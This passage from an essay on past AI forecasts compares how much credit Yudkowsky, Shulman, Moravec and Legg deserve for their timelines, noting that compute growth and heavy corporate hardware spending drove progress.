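A forecaster who reasons like this expects most of the routes to fail and can't say which one will work, so nanotechnology and emulation falling behind counts little against them. This reasoning was also a good general argument against Shulman's late date. But such an argument is almost impossible to get wrong on the details, so it deserves less credit when the date turns out right.

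Moravec and Legg, who both arrived at 2028, bet more specifically on the growth of computing power. That growth has been one of the main causes of progress, so they have a better claim than Yudkowsky to have been right for the right reason. Their explanation was still incomplete. On one reading of his book, Moravec thought that progress in AI depended on ordinary researchers having cheap machines that were powerful enough, at about the level of a personal computer. The breakthroughs came from a few companies that could afford far more hardware than that, so they depended on spending as well as falling prices.
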